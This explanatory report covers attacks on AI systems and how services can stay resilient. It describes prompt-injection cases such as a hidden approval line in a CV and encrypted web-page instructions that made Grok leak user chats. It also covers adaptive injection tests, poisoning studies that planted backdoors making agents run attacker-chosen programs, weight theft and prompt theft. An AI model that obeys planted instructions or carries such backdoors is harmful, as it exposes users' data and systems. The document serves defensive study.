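# Attacks on AI Systems: How Societies Can Prepare and What Resilience Rules Should Require

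## What counts as an attack on an AI system, and what does resilience mean?

An AI system is a trained model together with the data, software, hardware and connections through which people use it. Examples include the chatbot on a bank's website and the program that reads scans in a hospital. An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to steal it or its data, to make it give wrong results, or to stop it working. Firms and public services now build AI systems into the services they provide. An AI-dependent service is one that slows, stops or goes wrong when an AI system it uses is unavailable or corrupted. Resilience is roughly how well that service and the society around it cope when this happens.

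A quarter of American workplaces use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in December 2026 by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. In Germany, the share of firms with ten or more employees that use AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a release from Destatis, the federal statistical office. Counting firms understates AI's reach because large firms use it more than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Census Bureau researchers, estimates that 18% of US firms used AI around the turn of the year, and weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated in February that at least 700 million people used a leading AI system every week, and the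 number has grown since.

These surveys measure use, which is only a loose guide to dependence. They count a firm that drafts advertisements with a chatbot the same as a firm whose claims department can't work when the model is down.

### The parts of an AI system and who controls them

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company asks the firm's AI assistant whether a policy covers flood damage. The question goes from the clerk's screen to software called an AI gateway, which attaches a secret key and forwards the question to the company that provides the model. Serving software in a data centre runs the question through the model and sends the answer back along the same route. If the assistant is an agent, meaning it can take actions as well as answer questions, it may also open the customer's file or send the customer a letter.

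| Part | What it is | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text, images and records from which the model learns | The developer, who takes much of it from websites and suppliers outside its control |
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training that make a model what it is; whoever copies them has the model | The developer, or anyone with a copy if the developer has published them |
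| Serving software | The programs that load the weights, feed requests to them and return answers | The model provider or a cloud company; the user organisation if it runs the model itself |
| AI gateway | Software that passes an organisation's requests to model providers and usually holds the keys to all of them | The user organisation, often running code that outsiders wrote |
| Agents and their tools | A model that can act, plus the mailboxes, databases and programs it may use | The user organisation sets the permissions; outside suppliers write many of the tools |
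| Data centre | The buildings, chips, power supply and network links | A cloud company, or a developer large enough to own its own |

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, add to this list the people and programs that label training data, the document collections that a model consults while running, and the channels that deliver updates. They call the whole stack the AI supply chain. They define it this broadly because organisations with nothing else in common may share a part of it.

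Control also depends on how an organisation buys its AI. Microsoft sells AI in three forms and divides the security work differently in each. A customer that buys a finished product, such as the Copilot assistant, is responsible for how its staff use it and for the data they put in or get out. A customer that builds its own application on Microsoft's AI platform must also secure that application. A customer that brings its own model and rents only the machines must protect the model, the data and the applications, while Microsoft provides the infrastructure. Buying the finished product therefore leaves the customer with the least security work, but also the least ability to fix problems. For example, if someone has altered the weights of a model that a provider runs, the customer cannot inspect or correct them.

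*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European standards body ETSI, assigns duties by role. According to AI News, the roles are developer, system operator and data custodian, and one organisation can hold several. A financial firm that takes a freely available model and trains it further to spot fraud is both developer and operator, though it may not think of itself as a developer. It can also be unclear who is responsible within a single company. At a workshop on AI in critical infrastructure run by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one participant described AI risk as a "hot potato" that senior executives toss to one another.

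### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify the damage from an attack by which of three properties the system loses. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can get it. A thief who copies a developer's model weights breaches confidentiality, and the developer may not notice because the original remains in place. Integrity means that data and programs have not been improperly changed. An attacker can violate it by adding false records to the data used to train a bank's fraud detector, so that the detector allows certain payments. Availability means that the system works when people need it. An attacker can disrupt it by flooding a hospital's booking assistant with junk requests until patients cannot get an answer.

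The US standards agency, NIST, classifies attacks on models under almost the same three headings in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, 2025), with privacy in place of confidentiality. It defines an availability attack as one that disrupts timely and reliable access to the model, an integrity attack as one that causes incorrect output, and a privacy attack as one that reveals something about the training data.

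Loss of availability is usually obvious within minutes, but loss of integrity may not be. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an electricity grid operator uses a vendor-supplied assistant that looks up information in engineering manuals, incident tickets and vendors' notices. An attacker corrupts one of those sources. During a busy shift, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired engineer accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure. Every part of the AI system is still running normally. The case isn't evidence of how often such things happen, but it illustrates why checking that an AI system is running is a poor test of whether it is safe to rely on.

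### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and failures with no attacker

In its analysis of AI risks to infrastructure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA distinguishes three kinds of event that news reports often confuse. IBM's *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* summarises the analysis.

- **Attacks on AI systems.** The AI system is the target. Someone hides an instruction in an email, a company's AI assistant reads the email, and the assistant forwards confidential files to the sender. (The name for this trick is prompt injection.)
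- **Attacks on other systems carried out with AI.** The AI system is the tool. A criminal has a model write convincing letters that coax passwords out of hospital staff. The model works as the criminal wishes, and the hospital may own no AI whatever.
- **Failures with no attacker.** A provider installs a faulty update and its chatbot goes silent, or a model invents a drug dose. Nobody intended harm.

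In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) group incidents differently in their plans for NIST's guidance. AI is the object of an incident when somebody has compromised its security, and the subject when its use or malfunction has done harm. The second category therefore includes both malfunctions and criminal misuse, which CISA separates from each other. The grouping makes sense for NIST's purpose because attacks on AI call for an update to existing cybersecurity practice, while harms done by AI need guidance built around the harm.

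Raunak and Cihon borrow a working definition of an attack on AI from the playbook of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between the US government and industry. It covers any event that "actually or imminently" endangers one of the three properties and happens "without lawful authority". The property may belong to the AI system, to another system that it enables or creates, or to the information that either of them stores. The word "imminently" means that the definition includes attacks that defenders stop just in time. The phrase "without lawful authority" excludes cases where a provider withdraws a model under a lawful order from a court or government, even though customers lose the service.

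Some cases fall between an attack on AI and misuse of it. Raunak and Cihon list the theft of a model as an attack on AI. But they list it as misuse when an attacker trains an uncensored version of a model on the original's answers, a technique called distillation. The original developer might well regard both as theft. An agent that obeys a planted instruction and then breaks into another company's network belongs in both categories, because it is first the target of an attack and then the tool for another.

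For someone who runs an AI-dependent service, it is useful to group attacks on its AI system with failures that involve no attacker. Both leave the service without an AI system it can trust, and staff may be unable to tell them apart in the first hour. In either case, they immediately need another way to do the work. The difference matters later because, unlike a faulty update, an attacker may still be inside the system and may try again. Attacks carried out with AI are less directly relevant to such a service. Thapa and colleagues expect AI to lower attackers' costs and give defenders less time to respond, which also applies when the target is an AI system.

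### Resilience and prevention

Bengio and colleagues define resilience as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Their definition is meant for whole societies and for shocks as different as a cyberattack and an engineered disease, but it applies equally well to one small service. For example, a pharmacy that uses an AI system to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations resists a shock by limiting who may edit the list of drugs the system consults. It absorbs a shock if its pharmacists can check urgent prescriptions by hand while the system is down. It recovers when it restores a clean version of the system and clears the backlog. It adapts if it then arranges for a second supplier or has its staff practise the manual check every month.

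Resisting overlaps with prevention, and Bengio and colleagues don't treat it quite consistently. Their glossary leaves it out and defines resilience only as absorbing, adapting and recovering. Resilience differs from prevention because it covers what happens after prevention has failed. They argue that prevention will sometimes fail however good the safeguards are, because technical protections can fail in use and because some risks come from the way an AI system interacts with other systems, which no developer controls. The pharmacy also has a simpler reason to focus on resilience, since it cannot guard its provider's model weights but can keep a drug reference book on the shelf.

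Bengio and colleagues report that efforts to build resilience to AI risks are uneven and largely untested, and that there is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against these risks. Much of the case for resilience measures rests on experience from other fields, such as disaster relief and public health, where research suggests that preparation reduces vulnerability and improves recovery.

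### Impact tolerance, recovery time and fallback

British financial regulators have developed the most precise vocabulary for this kind of planning. They assume that disruptions will happen. *Operational resilience* (2021), which the Bank of England issued jointly with two other regulators, says that many firms might not be planning on that basis. The regulators also shifted the focus from individual computer systems to the services that outsiders receive, because customers care about whether a payment arrives rather than which server failed.

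Impact tolerance is the central term in the resilience rules for British banks and insurers. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises these firms, defines it as the maximum tolerable level of disruption to an important service. A firm must express it as a length of time and may add other measures, such as the number of transactions held up. The firm must set this limit in advance, regardless of the disruption's cause or probability. Disregarding probability suits AI well, since nobody can yet say with much confidence how likely a given attack is.

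Suppose the pharmacy receives sixty prescriptions an hour, ten of them urgent. The owner sets the impact tolerance at a maximum wait of one hour for urgent prescriptions and a maximum backlog of 200 prescriptions in total.

The fallback is the other way of delivering the service, here the pharmacists and their reference book. By hand they can check 20 prescriptions an hour. They take the ten urgent ones first, so these stay within their limit, and the queue of the rest grows by 40 an hour:

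60 arriving − 20 checked by hand = 40 more waiting each hour, and 200 ÷ 40 = 5 hours.

Recovery time is how long it takes to restore the AI system itself. The pharmacy has five hours to do this with the fallback, but only one hour without it, because nobody is checking prescriptions and the urgent ones reach their limit after an hour. Engineers call this target the recovery time objective, which NIST's *RTO* glossary entry defines as the time a system's components can spend in recovery before the organisation's work suffers. Impact tolerance therefore applies to the service, while recovery time applies to the system behind it, and a better fallback allows the system to be down for longer before the service exceeds its tolerance.

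The slack shrinks when demand rises, so the Prudential Regulation Authority wants tolerances to hold at peak times too. If 80 prescriptions an hour arrive during a flu outbreak, the queue grows by 60 an hour and reaches 200 after three hours and twenty minutes.

This arithmetic holds only if the pharmacy knows its checker has stopped. Suppose someone has tampered with the drug list, so that the checker approves a dangerous pair of drugs. Sixty prescriptions an hour still go out on time, and the service stays inside every limit. The Prudential Regulation Authority allows for part of this problem. It accepts that carrying on can do more harm than suspending a service when a firm cannot vouch for its data, and it does not want a firm to restart too early just to meet its own tolerance. The pharmacy should switch the checker off and let the queue grow. But it has to notice the tampering first,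 and a limit on waiting times will not help it do that.

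## How are AI systems attacked?

Attackers can tamper with the data an AI system consults, such as the pharmacy's drug list. They can also plant instructions in the text a model reads, copy its weights, corrupt the software around it or take the service offline. The easiest of these attacks is planting instructions, which a job applicant can try with a word processor, while copying a leading developer's weights may take the resources of an intelligence service.

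### Prompt injection

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In a direct attack, the attacker types an instruction into the AI system, perhaps to make a shop's chatbot reveal its confidential instructions. In an indirect attack, the attacker hides the instruction in an email, document or web page and waits for someone else's AI system to read it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an AI model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. The applicant needs no access to the recruiter's system and hardly any technical skill.

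The attack works because the recruiter's software joins its own instruction and the CV into one text. The model reads that text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Developers can put a label in front of the CV to mark it as data, but the label is also just tokens. Training makes the model tend to treat labelled text as data, and well-chosen text can override that tendency.

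Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which a visitor typed a database command into a web form and the database ran it. Programmers solved this by setting the structure of the command before adding the visitor's words, so the database could never read those words as a command. That solution depends on a formal grammar. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that ordinary language has no such grammar to separate orders from information. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

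The harm an attack can do depends on what the AI system has access to. A chatbot without tools gives a bad answer, while an agent with access to a mailbox can send its contents to a stranger. In August 2026 Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security firm Adversa, demonstrated data theft through Grok, Elon Musk's AI assistant. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), Utevsky put encrypted instructions on a web page. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Grok decrypted the instructions, followed them and sent the user's chats and other personal data to the attacker. Filters missed the instructions because they scan text as it arrives, when the instructions were still encrypted. Grok's developer had known about the flaw since June, but Grok was still leaking data when the article was published.

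In the same week, the security firm Varonis demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. One click on a prepared link was enough to expose a victim's inbox, calendar and cloud storage, Notebookcheck reported. SC Media, apparently describing the same flaw, named the target as Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, but a more detailed account from the United Nations University says the flaw affected only the consumer version, Copilot Personal. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* describes a separate flaw, which Varonis disclosed in June, that exposed business users' email and files. Microsoft has patched both, but it did not fix the consumer flaw, which Varonis reported in December 2025, until 18 August 2026.

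UNU adds that in the consumer version, a planted instruction could write itself into the assistant's long-term memory of the user. It then survived password changes and a move to a new device, until the user deleted it from the memory settings.

### How well models now resist

Recent models are much harder to fool than those of 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By autumn 2026, attacks from the contest worked less than 1% of the time on the latest Gemini models and some Claude models.

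That last figure comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team suspected that human testers had reached their limit, and built an automated attacker from sixteen copies of a model, which worked in pairs and shared notes on what had nearly succeeded. The attacker had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. In every scenario, it had to make an agent take one particular action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a blood pressure reading when the user had asked to book a tutor. The table gives the results with Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model.

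| Model under attack | Scenarios it resisted for the first 150 tries | Scenarios it resisted for all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Attack success depended heavily on the attacker's strength. When three weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 tries. A robustness score therefore holds only against attackers no stronger than the one used in the test, and it goes out of date when a stronger model appears.

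In some ways the test was harder on the models than a real attack would be. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model, and their attacker received a score after each try. A criminal writing to a stranger's mailbox would get no such score, but a patient one can buy access to the same model and practise on it first. The actions the attacker tried to trigger were also harmless, so a model had no other reason to refuse them. In a smaller test with the outside defences on and a different attacker, attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries.

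Repeated attempts help attackers even when a single attempt usually fails. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 working as a coding agent, which show that an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, at least one in a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so some targets seem to resist nearly every attempt. Still, even a low success rate per message can leave a firm exposed if its agent reads thousands of messages from strangers.

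### Filters and limits on action

A defender can work on the text a model reads or on the actions an agent may take. Filters scan incoming text for planted instructions, and extra training teaches a model to ignore them. Both defences are easy to add to an existing system. They looked excellent in early tests because the testers used a fixed list of attacks. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences using attacks that adapted to each defence. Most of the twelve had let almost no attacks through in their original tests, but the adaptive attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time. David C is especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase.

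Some defenses limit what a model can do, on the assumption that it will sometimes be fooled. David C recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. An insurer's agent reading a claimant's letter should then be unable to open other customers' files, whatever the letter contains. *Threats to AI infrastructure*, from the security firm Red Canary, similarly recommends separate keys and passwords for agents that read public web pages and agents that handle internal data. If one key gives access to both, an attacker can use a message planted on a public page to reach private files.

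The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich published in 2025. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan, for example "read the letter, find the amount claimed, enter it in the file". A separate model reads the letter but has no tools and can only return the amount. An ordinary program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action. A planted instruction to email the customer list has no effect because the plan has no such step, though the claimant can still lie about the amount.

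On AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind it aims to stop succeeded, and it used nearly three times as much text processing. Newer tests are less flattering:

- *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) built fresh attack cases on which 17.5% of attacks succeeded without any defence. CaMeL cut this to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, a filter, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so a difference of two attacks separates the two defences.
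- *AgentDyn* (2026) used more realistic tasks, in which agents sometimes have to follow helpful instructions that they find along the way. Nearly all the defences that had looked almost perfect on older tests struggled. CaMeL let no attacks through, but it also completed no tasks at all, according to *AutoDojo* (2026), which adds that CaMeL needs extensive rules written for each group of tasks.
- *INFUSE* (2026) tried the approach on agents that type free-form computer commands. Progent, a system that checks each action against a list of permitted ones, cut useful work by 64% to 75% on three of four models. A simplified version of CaMeL cost less but barely reduced successful attacks. Of the defences added in this round, only one that worked on the model itself measurably improved security.

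The pattern fits how these designs work. CaMeL plans its steps before reading any outside content, so it suits tasks whose steps are known in advance and fails at open-ended requests such as "deal with whatever is in my inbox". *INFUSE* shows that limits are hard to write when an agent can type almost anything. Its testers rebuilt only CaMeL's central idea, so the result doesn't show that the full system fails with such agents.

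Few people have seriously tried to attack these designs. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a defence that had cut the success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They used one small model and one attack template, and they say the result is consistent with the idea that such limits are harder to beat than filters but does not establish it.

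CaMeL leaves another gap when agents work together, because it trusts the request an agent receives even though it treats whatever the agent's tools return as untrusted. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), one agent passes text containing a planted instruction to a second agent that handles email. The second agent's planning model treats the instruction as part of the request and sends private data to the attacker.

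Limits on what an AI system can do look like the better main defence for a claims department or a pharmacy, where the steps rarely change, with filters and a well-trained model as earlier layers. Strict limits may remove most of what an open-ended assistant can do. Its operator can instead require a person to approve payments and outgoing messages, but this check fails when the person is tired or approves everything. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

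### Data poisoning and backdoors

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model's training data or the documents it uses for reference. Poisoning the reference documents is simpler. The attacker needs permission to edit them, or a supplier who accepts the edit without checking it, and the model then repeats the false entry as fact. Poisoning the training data takes longer but can produce a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker.

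Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, perhaps 0.1%. For a large model, this would mean an impractical number of pages. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

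The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a snippet of normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They wanted the models to write normally until they saw the trigger, then produce nonsense. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes. This made 24 combinations, and they trained three models for each, 72 in all.

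To measure success, the team gave each model 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger and compared the randomness of what it wrote next. They used a standard measure called perplexity, on which a rise of 50 already means visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise passed 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion:

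420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016% of the training text.

The largest models were trained on over twenty times more clean text than the smallest, but this didn't protect them. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example. If the pattern continues, larger training sets will help attackers, who will have more places to plant documents without needing to plant more documents.

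The headline number comes from tests of a simple behaviour, writing gibberish, and Anthropic cautions that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also measured the models before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and did not test whether the backdoor would survive it. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

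Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the training text of three small models, completed the models' later training with clean data, and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker when a request contained a trigger. In the most effective version, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, did this at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests that contained the trigger. The figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a buyer who checked only their abilities would not have noticed the backdoor.

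The amount of poison was far larger, however, as a 0.1% share was about half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with a less effective trigger, and success on the largest model fell from 20% to 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from a single training run, but the agent never ran the command without the trigger, so the backdoor had survived in a weak form. The two studies show that a few hundred documents can plant a harmless quirk and that a harmful action can survive later training, but nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents can reliably plant a harmful action that survives.

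Later training sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the attacker poisoned the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of them, or about 90 examples, was enough to make the backdoor work more than 90% of the time. A round of training on unpoisoned human preference data then disabled it. A backdoor from the first stage of training may be harder to remove than one added near the end, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

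Developers can prefer trusted sources and screen the data they collect, but a screen has to be almost perfect to catch a few hundred documents among billions. The organisation using the model can't inspect the training data, but it can limit and check the agent's actions, which can stop a backdoor from running a harmful command. As with prompt injection, this defence doesn't help when the harm lies in the answer itself. For documents that a model consults, the operator can keep a clean copy and compare it with the live one. The pharmacy could also send a known dangerous pair of drugs through its checker every hour, which would expose crude tampering but not one altered entry among thousands.

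### Theft of model weights

Model weights are files that a thief can copy. The thief may use a stolen password, a flaw in the serving software, a bribed employee or physical access to the machines. Whoever has the copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring, and can train it further so that it stops refusing requests. Some methods of finding prompt injections require access to the weights, and the thief can run these in private before attacking services that use the original model.

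Distillation, or training a second model on the original's answers, requires a great many questions but no break-in. Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026), an opinion article by a US Army Reserve officer, warns that attackers can spread the questions over many accounts and addresses to avoid limits on use. The imitation may be weaker than the original, and the attacker does not obtain the original's weights.

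*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research institute RAND, introduced the scale of security levels that people in the field now use for this problem. Each level describes the attacker that a developer's defences should be able to stop.

| RAND security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
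| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state's cyber agency | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

Each level adds security measures to those of the level below. The measures include keeping the weights on a few closely watched machines, cutting the number of people who can read them, vetting staff, limiting how much data can leave the building's network, and using chips that keep the weights encrypted in memory. Nevo and colleagues judged that nobody could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would require years of work and help from national security agencies.

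Developers use the levels to tie security to what a model can do. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends roughly level 2 for a model that could give serious help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Using the scale this way has two weaknesses. A developer's statement that it meets a level is weaker evidence than an outside test, and the scale's budgets are based on 2024 prices for skilled attackers. If AI makes attacks cheaper, as Thapa and colleagues expect, defences built to stop a million-dollar attack will face equally strong attacks from people with much less money.

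Attackers do not need to steal a model whose weights are published. Publishing the weights frees users from depending on any one provider, but it also lets anyone practise attacks on their own copy of the model.

### Compromised packages, model files and gateways

Most AI systems run largely on code that someone else wrote. Programmers download it in packages, and build tools often fetch the newest version automatically. An attacker who takes over a package author's account can publish a version with hidden code. The hidden code runs with whatever access the surrounding program has, and it usually looks for passwords and keys. Red Canary describes attackers who, in 2025, used the AI tools already installed on victims' machines to search for them.

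Attackers can also target an agent through its tool connectors. Many agents reach mailboxes and databases through small programs that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. Developers often install these connectors from public collections without reading the code. A malicious connector can read the data that passes through it and feed planted instructions to the agent.

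Some older file formats for AI models can include program code that runs as soon as someone loads the model, so a free model from a public site may install whatever its uploader wanted. Newer formats prevent this by storing only numbers, but those numbers can still contain a backdoor.

An AI gateway is a tempting target because it holds keys. An attacker who controls it can read and change the questions and answers, and run up bills on the stolen keys. Red Canary nevertheless recommends sending all model traffic through one central point so that security staff can log requests and spot odd ones. The advice is sound for monitoring, but it means that one compromised program exposes all the traffic and keys, so a firm that follows it should guard the gateway as carefully as its payment system.

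Most good defences here are long-standing security practices. An organisation can keep its own list of approved packages and connectors, install only versions it has checked, and run them in isolated environments with little network access. It can also use access keys that expire quickly and each unlock only one resource. Digital signatures show that a file came from a certain account and hasn't been altered since, but they don't help if the attacker controls that account. Waiting to check each new version also leaves known flaws unfixed for longer.

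### Attacks on availability

The simplest way to stop an AI-dependent service is to send it more requests than it can handle. AI systems are easier to overload than ordinary websites because each answer takes a lot of computing. The amount varies with the question, so an attacker can overload a system with fewer requests by choosing questions that take the most computing. With agents, the first harm may be financial, since one request can set off a long chain of paid steps. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) calls such attacks "denial of wallet."

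Providers respond by limiting how much each customer can use, and customers can cap their own spending. But a limit strict enough to stop an attacker who uses many accounts will also turn away real customers during busy hours. An agent that has hit its spending cap is as unavailable as one that has crashed, which may be enough for the attacker.

The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted is also an availability attack. Anthropic notes that someone could put the trigger for such a backdoor on selected websites, so that a poisoned model would produce nonsense when it fetched one of those pages.

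Attackers can also target the data centre. An article in Small Wars Journal describes tampering with the software that assigns work to machines. If that software receives false reports that overheated machines are idle, it sends them more work, and heat builds up in places the cooling system was not designed to handle. The article gives no case where this has happened to an AI data centre, and the attacker would first need deep access to the operator's systems. Operators can guard against this with temperature sensors and cut-off switches that don't depend on the same software.

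Attackers can disable an AI system without access to its software by burning or bombing the data center or cutting its power line. Guards, fences and backup generators help against small attacks. Against larger ones, the only real protection is a distant second site with enough spare chips to take over, since a backup copy of the weights is of little use without chips to run it. Such a site is expensive because idle chips bring in no revenue.

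The attacks differ in how soon people notice them and what it takes to undo them. A restart, for example, does not remove a backdoor from a model, because the system loads the same weights again.

| Attack | Property harmed | Ease of detection | Does a restart or restore repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection in a message, document or web page | Confidentiality, integrity | Hard from the text; easier from unusual actions in the logs | A new session clears it until the system reads the same text again; leaked data stays leaked |
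| Instruction planted in an assistant's memory | Confidentiality, integrity | Hard, since few users look at the memory | A restart doesn't; deleting the memory entry does |
| Poisoned documents that a model consults | Integrity | Hard without a clean copy to compare | Yes, if the backup is older than the tampering |
| Backdoor from poisoned training data | Integrity, sometimes availability | Very hard; ordinary tests look normal | No; older copies of the same weights usually contain it too |
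| Theft of weights | Confidentiality | Hard; the original stays in place | No |
| Imitation of a model through its answers | Confidentiality | Hard if the attacker uses many accounts | No |
| Compromised package, connector or gateway | All three | Moderate, with good logs of network traffic and key use | Only with a clean version and new keys |
| Model file with hidden code | All three | Moderate; scanners catch known tricks | Only after rebuilding the machine and replacing its keys |
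| Overload | Availability | Easy | Briefly; it returns until someone blocks the flood |
| Physical damage to a data centre | Availability | Immediate | No; the service needs repairs or another site |

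## How often do such attacks happen, and what have they done?

Nobody knows how often attackers target AI systems. Many victims don't notice, and those that do may keep quiet. The best evidence comes from traps that security firms have set and notices that some victims have published. Thieves have copied customers' prompts from several companies that run AI models, and criminals break into poorly protected AI software to steal keys and computing power. It is still unclear how likely an ordinary firm is to suffer either kind of attack.

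### Two million baited prompts

Between July and November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained unique web links and working login details, including keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Dragos put each piece of bait, known as a canary token, in one prompt and nowhere else, so anyone who used it must have obtained that prompt.

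Moore (2026) reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the bait had exposed breaches at three inference providers, companies that run models on their own machines and sell the answers. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew about the theft until Dragos told them.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest breach in detail. During a few short periods in late October, Dragos sent one provider a couple of hundred AWS keys, each in its own request, and the attacker got every one. Some of the keys came from requests the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic as it entered the provider's network. Within hours in some cases, the attacker tried the keys, searched the accounts for files and passwords, and tried to create new users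 to keep access. The same attacker seems to have broken into a second provider, because one rented server used secrets from both.

At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention flag, which is supposed to mean that the provider doesn't routinely store the prompt. The flag only covers storage, so it can't stop an intruder from copying requests as they arrive. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, adds that the providers handled the bait alongside real customers' requests, which Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied too. This inference is reasonable because the attackers had no obvious way to tell the two apart.

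Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one online marketplace, each request goes to the reseller offering the lowest price. Some resellers undercut the others and logged the prompts they received. One of them, working from a Mac on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on a server. The same person tested several AWS keys. Dragos had sent one of those keys through a different service, which was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace.

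Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for prompts marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention. The program that opened them was also triggered by prompts sent to American companies hosting the lab's models. Separately, 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, people in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it on three computers and three phones.

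### How the providers replied

OpenRouter is a gateway that passes customers' requests to many inference providers. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. (An endpoint is the address at which a provider offers a particular model.) It also said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. By 1 December it had not named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net. Dragos hasn't named the three breached providers either, so they may not be the ones OpenRouter removed.

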